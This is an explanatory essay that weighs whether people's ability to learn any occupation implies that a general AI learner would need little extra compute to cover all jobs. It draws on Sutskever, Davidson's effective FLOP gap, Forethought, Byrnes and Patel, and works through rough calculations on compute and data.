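# Whether people's ability to learn any occupation shows that general AI needs little extra compute

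## The argument and the gap it is meant to measure

A person who leaves school at eighteen could become a nurse, an electrician or an accountant. These jobs require very different training, but the same person could learn any of them, and the training is short compared with the eighteen years of growing up before it. Some people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) think this suggests how much computation general AI will need. If developers built an AI system that learned as well as people do, it could take on nearly any occupation after fairly brief training. Going from AI that does some human work to AI that does nearly all of it would then take little extra computation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Other forecasters expect AI to learn one skill at a time,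 so that each new kind of work requires its own data and computation.

The argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Human brains of nearly the same size and design do every occupation.
2. Training for one occupation is short beside the upbringing that precedes it.
3. An AI with an equal ability to learn could do the same, picking up any occupation from about as much experience as a person needs.
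4. Once such an AI exists, therefore, the jobs it cannot yet do will cost little extra computation.

Premise 1 is close to common knowledge. In the World Economic Forum's *How our ancient brains learn new things* (2016), the psychologist Marcel Just observes that human brains have changed little in a few thousand years, yet people have kept founding fields such as aeronautics and computer science. Just and coauthors had found that people work out how the concepts in an equation relate to one another with the same brain systems they use to understand sentences about quantities, so in that case at least, the brain put an existing system to a new use.

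Under premise 2, upbringing is part of what it takes to make the learner, which changes how to interpret some familiar comparisons. A teenager learns to drive with perhaps 30 hours of practice, while the developers of self-driving cars train their systems on vast amounts of driving data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has agreed that the two figures are not comparable, because the teenager also draws on a lifetime of experience. Someone who holds premise 2 can accept this and say that childhood uses most of the resources, which is why the teenager needs so little driving practice.

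Premise 3 is conditional, so a reader can accept it without believing that such an AI exists. It concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It also touches on continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as when an employee learns on the job. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a test built on a complex board game. The results suggested that AI systems in mid-2026 struggled to learn from experience.

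If making the learner takes computation C, and an average occupation takes extra computation c, then teaching the learner N occupations separately brings the total to C + N × c. Premise 4 is true if N × c is small compared with C. Short training for any one occupation does not guarantee this. If each of a thousand occupations took a hundredth of C, and they had nothing in common, the extra computation would be ten times C. The argument therefore depends partly on transfer, the degree to which learning one task reduces the training needed for another.

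### Learners, skills and "any job"

The argument concerns the ability to learn, which is different from skill. An eighteen-year-old who can learn accountancy usually cannot do any yet. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is highly skilled but will never learn to keep accounts. A general learner here means a system that can learn any occupation from about as much experience as a person needs, even if at first it knows little and is of no use to an employer. Developers could also train so many separate skills into a system that it covered a large share of paid work without being a general learner.

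The phrase "people can learn any job" also runs together three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it means for people | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person can learn any one job | Pick any person and any job, and with training that person could do that job | One learner, which developers copy and then train separately for each job |
| A person can learn all jobs | One person could hold the skills of every job together | One system with every skill at once |
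| For every job, some person can learn it | Someone could learn each job, though perhaps a different person each time | A collection of systems, each suited to certain jobs |

For every job, there is someone who can learn it, since people are doing those jobs now. This is the weakest of the claims, and it would be true even if nurses and accountants had such different abilities that neither could have learned the other's job. The claim that one person could learn every job is false, if only because there isn't enough time. At two years of training each, about 22 occupations would fill a 45-year working life.

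The argument requires that a person could learn any one job, not all of them, because a developer can copy a software learner and train one copy as a nurse's assistant and another as a bookkeeper. The claim also needs to hold for only one person, however unusual. If that person could have learned any job on the list, a developer who matched their learning ability would have what premise 3 describes.

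### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

The claim that the remaining jobs would take "little extra computation" needs a unit and a starting point. Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it through an enormous series of arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 at under 10^26 operations each. Because the quantities are large, forecasters usually compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

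A raw count of operations misses improvements in method. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same level of ability with a tenth of the operations, each operation is worth ten of the old ones. Effective compute takes this into account:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms that use it

The measure has known weaknesses. Ho (2026) explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and that some improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so no single multiplier fits both. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

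The argument is meant to measure the effective FLOP gap. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defined this gap as the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of them.

A cognitive task is "any part of the workflow that could in principle be done remotely", or anything else in the work that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. A plumber does cognitive work when looking at and listening to the fault, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from moment to moment. Davidson divides work into subtasks small enough that AI either can or cannot do each one.

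The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task in these percentages by the share of people's 2020 earnings that came from performing it. A task that accounts for one hundredth of the world's wages counts for 1%, regardless of how many people do it.

AI can "readily perform" a task if using it for that task would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could make the arrangements within a year. This excludes AI that could do the work only after a long reorganisation of the workplace. Davidson had engineering and workflow changes in mind, so it is unclear whether a system that needs six months of instruction before it can keep accounts counts as readily able to keep them today. If it does, a general learner would pass a large part of the scale as soon as it was finished.

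Davidson calls the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The 20% mark corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and about half of that went to labour. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of over $40 billion, about 0.4% of that sum. But revenue can't establish whether AI has reached the mark, because it measures what customers pay for the AI they have adopted, while the mark depends on what they could profitably adopt within a year.

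At the 100% mark, AI can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson allows this AI to be one system or many narrow ones working together, and thinks the model fits many narrow systems better. So developers could reach the upper end of the gap by combining specialised systems, without building the general learner of premise 3.

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible. He bases this on loose evidence from machine learning and biology. In his best-guess scenario, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP and the 100% mark at 10^36 FLOP, both measured at 2020 levels of algorithmic efficiency.

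It is hard to say where present systems stand on that scale. Suppose a 2026 training run uses 10^26 operations and efficiency has grown at a steady rate for six years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to 10^32 of the 2020 operations, exactly Davidson's 20% mark. At twofold a year it falls more than 4 OOMs short of that mark, and at fiftyfold it passes the 100% mark. The steady rate is a simplification, since Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, but the uncertainty about algorithms is still at least as wide as Davidson's gap.

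### Why the width of the gap matters

Dividing the gap by the rate at which developers increase effective compute gives the time needed to cross it. Davidson first estimated this rate without counting any help from AI itself. Higher spending, better chips and better algorithms together added about 0.5 OOMs a year, so a gap of 4 OOMs would take 8 years to cross. Davidson's fuller model, which lets AI speed up research and economic growth along the way, gave about 5 years with best-guess inputs and a median of 3 years across many simulations with varied inputs. Ho's more recent estimate for algorithms alone is tenfold, or 1 OOM, a year, which is double Davidson's first estimate for all three sources combined.

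A narrow gap would leave governments and companies less time between AI's first very large economic effects and the point at which it could do all cognitive work. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists time for safety research among the reasons to care about speed. Systems that resemble later, dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves would probably be especially useful to study, and a faster crossing of the gap leaves less time to study them. If premise 4 is right and AI becomes a general learner near the 20% mark, the gap should lie towards the bottom of Davidson's range.

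Davidson did not use the argument, however. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight factors that affect the size of the gap, from the limits of existing AI to the effect of brain size on ability in animals and people, but the human capacity to learn any occupation is not among them. The closest point is under the eighth factor, the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job, where Davidson says that most high-level tasks may come within AI's reach almost together, since they draw on much the same abilities or have many subtasks in common.

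A toy model in the report shows how this could happen. It has 100 low-level tasks, and every high-level task uses 90 of them. AI becomes able to do the low-level tasks one at a time in random order. Employers don't use AI for part of a high-level task until it can do 80 of the 90, because doing so earlier is too much trouble. On average, AI reaches that point when it can do about 89 of the 100. It has almost no effect on the economy before then, and the last 11 low-level tasks take it from its first substantial use to the automation of everything.

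Davidson's remark relies on overlap between tasks, whereas the argument from human learning relies on the learner's ability and could hold with much less overlap if each occupation took little enough training to learn. In a shorter account of the work, Davidson warns that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores the possibility that AI is far better at some tasks than at others. This warning applies to both arguments. An AI with great strengths in a few kinds of work might reach the 20% mark long before anyone built a general learner. The gap would then include the compute needed to get from that AI to a general learner, and premise 4 doesn't limit that amount because it applies only once the learner exists.

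## The case that one general learner makes every job cheap

Premise 3 supposes an AI that learns as well as people do. Ilya Sutskever, who leads Safe Superintelligence, described such an AI in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks people adopted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in reaction to narrow programs such as chess engines, because they wanted an AI that could do everything. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then seemed to offer a way to get one, because more of it made models better at almost everything at once. Sutskever thinks the term and pre-training together left people with the wrong picture of the goal. If an AGI must already know how to do everything, then "a human being is not an AGI", because each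 person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead.

Sutskever imagines an AI that is like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student that knows very little. Its developers would release it even so, sending one copy to become a programmer and another to become a doctor, and each copy would learn its work partly by trial and error. Patel contrasted this with the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI can already do every job, and said that Sutskever was proposing "a mind which can learn to do every single job". Sutskever agreed, and also agreed that the AI would enter the economy much as a new employee joins an organisation.

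Developers who release a mind that can already do every job must pay for all the training beforehand, including training for jobs that few customers want. If they instead release a mind that can learn every job, they pay for the learner once and then for training in each occupation as demand appears. One copy could be earning money as a bookkeeper while another was still learning to be a paralegal. Patel added that copies might pool what they had learned, which human workers cannot do.

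In an interview with Patel, Sutskever compared two students to explain what present models lack. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the student with less practice to have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". When Patel asked what the other student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said only that some people have the "it" factor. He believes people's ability to learn proves that a machine could do the same, and that some principle of machine learning explains this ability. He declined to discuss his ideas about that principle in public, so he didn't explain how to build a general learner.

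Sutskever also doubted that a hundredfold increase in the scale of training would transform everything. He expects progress to come from new research ideas, and noted that some of the most important ones needed little hardware to test. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models use, used no more than 64 of the graphics chips available in 2017. However, testing an idea takes much less computation than building the best possible system with it, and Sutskever accepted that more computation helps in building such a system. His remarks don't establish the size of C, the computation needed to make the learner.

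### Learning methods that carry over to new work

A common objection to rapid automation is that AI would need millions of step-by-step records of people doing each job, which would take years or decades to collect. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that today's methods need far too much data. But Forethought expects AI to automate AI research and find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so developers would no longer be using today's methods.

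The reply depends on a distinction between a trained network and a learning algorithm. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, which hold its skills after training. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts those numbers. Forethought argues that trained networks generalise badly to new kinds of work, while learning algorithms generalise very well. The poor generalisation people observe in trained networks is therefore a reason to doubt that one finished network could take over all work immediately, but not that one learning algorithm could eventually produce AI for every job.

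Forethought's clearest example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero begins with the rules of a game and a network whose numbers are random. It plays against itself, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then adjusts the network to fit the results. A network trained this way on chess is useless at Go, but DeepMind used the same procedure to train another network that could beat the best existing Go programs.

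The Transformer is a similar case. Google researchers developed it to process text, and others have since used it for images, audio and robot control. A Transformer that has learned only to predict text cannot label a photograph, but another network with the same design can learn to.

Forethought's remaining example is the human brain. A physicist can't practise medicine just by knowing physics, but could have used the same learning ability to become a doctor instead. Evolution shaped that ability in people who hunted on the savannah, yet it also works for reading, abstract mathematics and every modern occupation. Forethought adds that AI companies could deliberately test whether a learning method carries over to new tasks, which evolution never did.

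These examples support the claim that one method can work in many fields. They give much less support to premise 4, the claim that the remaining jobs will need little extra computation, because a method can transfer perfectly to a new field and still need a lot of computation each time someone uses it.

| Example | What carries over | What it takes to learn something new |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The procedure of learning from games against itself | Full training from a random start, with tens of millions of practice games |
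| The Transformer | The design of the network | Training on data of the new kind, often in very large amounts |
| A person | The brain's way of learning, and what the person learned in childhood | Training for the new occupation |

With AlphaZero, learning ten games takes about ten times as much compute as learning one. If AI learned occupations in this way, the total would be N × C, and each later job would take as much compute as the first. An eighteen-year-old can learn accountancy quickly partly because they already know a lot, such as how to read, do arithmetic and deal with other people. Premise 2, that job training is short compared with upbringing, is therefore evidence about an already trained brain as much as about the brain's learning algorithm. Premise 4 holds only if the AI's equivalent of childhood is useful in every job, and Forethought considers this kind of generalisation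 weak in current networks.

Forethought describes a possible way around this, which it calls an in-between case. Language models can already learn a little from the instructions and examples in a prompt, without any change to the numbers in the network. Forethought imagines future networks in which those numbers mostly encode the ability to learn, while temporary internal states hold the knowledge of a particular job. Such a network would be both a trained network and a learning algorithm, like the eighteen-year-old. Forethought thinks this may take changes to network design as large as the Transformer was.

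### An AI that works out what it does not know

Steven Byrnes puts the ability to work things out at the centre of general intelligence. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he writes that the "general" in AGI should mean "general as in not specific", as when someone says that Boston has nice weather in general, rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. An AGI in this sense might be unable to predict how proteins fold. If asked to, it would download AlphaFold, the existing program for that task, or, if none existed, read the scientific literature and start inventing one.

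Byrnes was answering Blake Richards, a researcher in neuroscience and AI at McGill University, who had argued from the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem implies that, across all possible tasks, a learning algorithm that does better than its rivals on some must do worse on others. Richards accepted that many possible tasks are ones nobody would want done, and that an AI could be as general as a person, perhaps more so. But he did not expect any single system to fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a visit from someone's grandmother.

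Byrnes replied that folding proteins and directing traffic take almost entirely different skills, but working out how to build a system for each draws on many of the same abilities. As an illustration, he imagined giving the young John von Neumann, a mathematician who made major contributions to several sciences, the relevant literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. Von Neumann might manage to build a leading protein-folding system, and with a robotics laboratory and another 30 years he might build a robot traffic guard. Byrnes says only "maybe" to each, but he doesn't think it outlandish to expect success. If an AGI proved bad at writing advertisements, it could train another AI to help.

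Byrnes makes a good case that one AI could eventually get every kind of work done, but this doesn't settle how much computation it would need. Thirty years of full-time work is about 60,000 hours, more than half of the waking hours in a childhood, and any specialist systems that the AGI trained along the way would need more computation. Learning an occupation from people who already practise it should usually take far less computation than inventing it. Byrnes's kind of generality therefore helps the argument most as a fallback for the jobs where teaching fails.

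Around 2011 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, popularised the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. He suggested that the brain might use a single learning algorithm for most of its abilities, such as seeing, hearing and moving, and cited experiments in which brain tissue that normally handles sound learned to process signals from the eyes. He hoped that AI researchers could look for that algorithm instead of writing thousands of separate programs.

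*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this hypothesis with "evolved modularity", the view that the mind is a collection of largely innate mechanisms and that learning mostly adjusts them. The dispute affects how hard the learner is likely to be to build. If one algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities, a developer mainly needs to find that algorithm, whereas if there are many innate mechanisms, the developer may have to recreate each one. Byrnes is close to Ng's view, estimating that well over 90% of the brain's volume runs learning algorithms during a person's lifetime and that the genome more or less fixes what the rest does. Volume is a rough guide at best, since a small innate structure could have a large effect on what the rest of the brain learns.

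A reader can accept that people are general learners without going as far as Ng. According to *General intelligence*, a reference article on the concept, people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler task. People are still general enough to have worked out special relativity, though nobody is born with a special ability for it. The argument about occupations needs only this weaker kind of generality, provided that the harder subjects don't take too much effort to learn.

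### The cost of upbringing and of job training

A rough calculation shows how much extra computation the argument allows for. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours, or 3.8 × 10^8 seconds, by the age of eighteen. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, a common middle guess, the upbringing takes about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

A long professional training of four years at 2,000 hours a year takes 8,000 hours, or about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Learning one occupation therefore adds 8% to the compute used during the upbringing, an increase of 0.03 orders of magnitude.

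The guess about the brain's speed makes no difference to the 8%. If r is the number of FLOP per second, it appears in both costs and cancels:

job training ÷ upbringing = (8,000 hours × r) ÷ (105,000 hours × r) ≈ 0.08

If the brain did a hundred times as much computation per second as assumed, the upbringing and the job training would each take a hundred times as many FLOP, and the ratio between them would stay the same. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than people think, which could make the learner harder to build. The compute needed to learn every later job would rise in the same proportion.

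The next step is to cover the whole economy. The US government's occupational classifications distinguish roughly 900 occupations. Suppose a developer makes one learner, copies it 900 times and gives each copy a different four-year training. Suppose also that there is no transfer between occupations, so that even a nurse's training does nothing to shorten a midwife's. Using N for the number of occupations, as before, the total is:

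total ÷ upbringing = 1 + N × 0.076 = 1 + 900 × 0.076 ≈ 70

The developer would need about 70 times the computation used to make the learner, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. Shorter training or some transfer would reduce this.

| What the AI learns | Total, as a multiple of the upbringing | Increase in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| One occupation, 8,000 hours | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| 900 occupations, 8,000 hours each, no transfer | 70 | 1.8 |
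| 900 occupations, 2,000 hours each, no transfer | 18 | 1.3 |
| 900 occupations, 8,000 hours each, with transfer saving 90% of the training | 8 | 0.9 |

People cannot copy a finished upbringing, so a society that wants one worker in each occupation has to raise 900 children. In the same units, that takes about 970 upbringings, roughly 14 times what the developer needs. Much of the saving in the argument therefore comes from being able to copy software after its general education.

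The 8% figure somewhat favors the argument, because it counts every waking hour of childhood, including play and meals, but only the working hours of job training. Counting all waking hours in both periods gives four years against eighteen, or 22%. The total for 900 occupations without transfer is then about 200 times the upbringing, or 2.3 OOMs. Which count is fairer depends on whether a trainee's evenings and weekends help them learn the job. For an AI that could train without breaks, 8% seems more appropriate.

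The effective FLOP gap starts at the 20% mark, while this calculation starts with a finished general learner. Even so, on these figures, training 900 copies separately could not account for a gap as large as Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs.

### What the calculation takes for granted

By far the most important assumption is that the AI already learns a job as efficiently as a person does. Let k stand for how many times more experience the AI needs for a job than a person would, relative to the cost of its own upbringing:

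total ÷ upbringing = 1 + N × k × 0.076

The figure of 70 assumes that k is 1. If k is 10, the total for 900 occupations rises to about 685 times the compute of the upbringing, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, and training for one occupation takes three quarters as much compute as the upbringing.

Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more tokens (pieces of text) than a person processes in a lifetime. This doesn't determine k, because if an AI needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person for both its general education and each job, the ratio would still be 8%. The argument weakens if the waste in general education is already near its limit, or if general education took unusually little data for its usefulness, while each new job still requires a great deal of data.

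Forethought's own suggestion for collecting data shows how much depends on k. It proposes that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience per job. Forethought expects a good learner to need no more examples than a person, so the learner would not have to use all the recordings. At ordinary working hours, the recordings for one job would come to about 670,000 hours, or 83 times an 8,000-hour training. If the learner did use them all, learning 900 occupations would take about 5,700 times the computation of the upbringing, or 3.8 OOMs, which is almost as large as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap.

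People who expect k to be low rely mainly on the human example. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, counts Davidson among the optimists. Davidson, now a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects AI to overcome its need for so much data fairly quickly, on the grounds that human learning shows it is possible. Human learning is good evidence that such a learner can exist, but weak evidence about how soon anyone will build one.

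Sample efficiency also helps only if there is experience to learn from. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills require practice, and that the data an AI would need in order to practise usually does not exist. It also argues that simulated practice would not solve the problem, partly because an AI cannot judge success at a task it does not yet understand. Forethought accepts a milder version of the point. Where a role is specific to one person, it expects the AI to shadow that person as a human apprentice would, which takes longer than learning from a thousand workers at once.

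The calculation also assumes that an hour of learning takes as much compute in childhood as in job training. That would be wrong if a developer had to enlarge the AI before it could master the hardest occupations, because every later hour would then take more compute. The calculation starts at birth, so it also leaves out whatever evolution contributed. Sutskever thinks evolution gave people a great deal for vision and movement but probably not much for mathematics and coding. If he is wrong about mathematics and coding, training the learner may take far more compute than the hours of a human childhood suggest.

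If all these assumptions hold, a developer who has a general learner can add almost any single occupation with less than a tenth of the computation used to create the learner. Covering every occupation would take less than 2 OOMs of extra computation even with no transfer between them, and less than 1 OOM if transfer saved nine tenths of the training. The learner could still require very little computation or an enormous amount. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes scenarios, common a decade or two earlier, in which a small team reaches superintelligence with so little computation that the machine could fit in a basement. Someone could reject those scenarios, expect the learner to need the largest training run in history, and still accept that adding jobs afterward would take comparatively little computation.

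The most disputed assumption is that developers will get an AI with human sample efficiency before they have automated most work by other means. Critics also doubt that the AI could get the practice it needs, especially where skilled workers cannot explain what they know. Four years may be too short to produce a fully competent worker, and a single learner may not succeed in every occupation, since individual people differ so much in what they learn well.

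## The case that AI gains breadth one skill at a time

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever in 2025, has since argued that present AI systems gain breadth much more laboriously than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he attributes most recent progress to more and better training data for each kind of work. He isn't sure that AI's sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years. If he is right, developers who want to add an occupation must supply training data for most of the skills in it.

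### How developers teach a model a new skill

Developers first need people who already have the skill. Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit experts to produce training data. Some are for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. By his account, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and write grading rubrics. The industry supplying this data earns billions of dollars a year.

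The model then practises through reinforcement learning. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes many attempts at the same task, and a program or another AI grades them. Training adjusts the network so that attempts like the higher-graded ones become more likely. Patel says a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

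Practice of this kind works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If p is one in a million, the chance is only 0.1%, and under pass-or-fail grading almost all the computation is wasted. The experts' examples raise p enough for practice to work, which is why Patel thinks developers need so many of them in every field.

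Patel doesn't convert any of this into computation, and the amount depends heavily on how many practice tasks each skill needs and how many attempts each task takes. Suppose each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. A skill with 1,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each takes 1 billion tokens, which is one ten-thousandth of a pre-training run of 10 trillion tokens. A skill with a million tasks and 1,000 attempts at each takes 10 trillion tokens, as many as the whole run. Adding 900 skills would therefore take 9% as many tokens as pre-training in the first case and 900 times as many, or about 3 OOMs, in the second. Paying the experts uses no computation, so it could slow developers down without widening the effective FLOP gap.

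To support his view that data drives progress, Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a stronger model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't learn the details of its design that way. If those details drove most of the progress, he argues, competitors would find it harder to catch up. The short gap is some evidence for his view, but design details may also spread because competitors read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. His argument also implies that once one developer has paid to give a model a skill, others can copy it for less.

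### How much data people and AI systems use

Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood, which is consistent with 105,000 waking hours over eighteen years. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold. A millionfold difference would take 200 trillion tokens, while 10 trillion is 50,000 times a person's total. Several leading open models have used about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times a person's total.

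Patel also compares learning to drive with training a self-driving car. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more data than a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. This fits Patel's claim if Tesla trained on all those miles. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million autonomous road miles are only about 70 times that waking life, less than 2 orders of magnitude, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

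| What is counted | Person | AI | AI's total ÷ person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or text tokens | 200 million by adulthood | 10 to 100 trillion | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| The person's senses as well, at 100 billion tokens | 100 billion by adulthood | 10 to 100 trillion | 100 to 1,000 |
| Information in bits, from the eyes or from text | 2.4 × 10^15 by age 12 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 0.07 |
| Hours of experience, Tesla | 93,000 by age 16 | 330 million | 3,600 |
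| Hours of experience, Waymo's road driving | 93,000 by age 16 | 6.7 million | 70 |

Measured in bits, a twelve-year-old has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as a corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains, which reverses the usual conclusion that AI models receive more data than people. The estimate assumes 200 million waking seconds and 4 bits per token. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each fiber carries roughly 10 bits a second. The calculation counts the two eyes as 1.2 eyes because they see much the same scene.

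Patel accepts that the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but doubts that this data explains why people learn so quickly, because people who grow up blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, makes the same point about blind and deaf people's fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Patel adds that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this is less convincing because a deaf child who grows up among fluent signers sees language all day.

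Children can also choose what to explore and ask about, whereas a model in pre-training is trained on whatever text it is given. Well-chosen questions could in theory account for the entire difference in how much data each needs, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* finds little evidence that children's actual choices are good enough.

Premise 4, the claim that the remaining jobs take little extra compute, depends less on these totals than on how much training each new skill takes after general education. Patel argues that even if evolution gave people a head start that AI has to make up in pre-training, a pretrained AI still needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

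But an AI can need far more teaching than a person to learn a skill, and that teaching can still take little computation compared with pre-training. If an AI needed 50,000 times a person's data for its general education and 100 times a person's teaching for each job, then k, the relative inefficiency in the previous section's formula, would be 1/500. Job training would be an even smaller share of the total than it is for people. If the AI also had to attempt every lesson 1,000 times, k would be 2, and learning 900 occupations would take about 140 times the computation of its general education.

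### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain may be much larger than any current model. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), while a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Some people therefore expect larger models to close much of the gap in sample efficiency.

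Patel tests this idea with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022, in what AI researchers call the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.
- N is the number of parameters (no longer the number of occupations).
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
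- A and B set the size of the losses due to limited parameters and limited data.
- a and b set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point the parameter term, A/N^a, is b/a or 0.82 times the data term, B/D^b. With unlimited parameters the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of:

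(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel's figure of about ten is therefore right. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, and their exponents give a factor of about 7. Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true of E, A and B, which drop out of the calculation, but not of the exponents. If a and b were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 1,024.

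The calculation also assumes a model that makes the best use of its training compute. Many developers train a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. For a model trained on nine times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the same formula gives a saving of about 30-fold. That would still leave most of a 50,000-fold difference.

The formula describes one way of training, in which the network generally trains on each piece of text once, so the result is not necessarily a limit on AI in general. Researchers have found ways to get more from the same text, such as repeating it, combining several networks and penalizing large parameter values more heavily. Training on a text four times can be almost as useful as training once on four times as much new text.

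A low loss is also different from competence at a job. The formula gives a loss of 3.64 for a model with unlimited parameters trained on only 200 million tokens, compared with 1.94 for the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. But people can keep accounts even though they predict the next token worse than language models did in 2022. The formula therefore doesn't show how much data an AI would need to learn accountancy.

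### The dispute over the learner driver

In 2026 Steven Byrnes debated the driving comparison with a critic who thought most of the apparent gap came from unfair comparisons. The critic described learner drivers as "fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of pre-training. Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already learned a great deal.

A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports the idea that people learn new tasks quickly largely because of what they already know. The researchers asked people to play a simple video game, then disguised its objects so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers hid all the main visual cues at once. Some said they had resorted to memorizing moves.

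Byrnes argued that no existing algorithm could use a lifetime of experience the way a teenager does. A developer can't take a generic learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, reading books and watching videos, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, he said, they would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

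The critic agreed that some algorithmic ideas were missing but disagreed that such a method would be far easier. Part of the difficulty is that the finished network has to run in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. The critic gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

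EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its surroundings and plans by predicting the results of possible actions. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human benchmark, but it scored below the benchmark on 11 games. Most of those 11 required long exploration to find rare rewards, and people may do better at them because they start with useful expectations.

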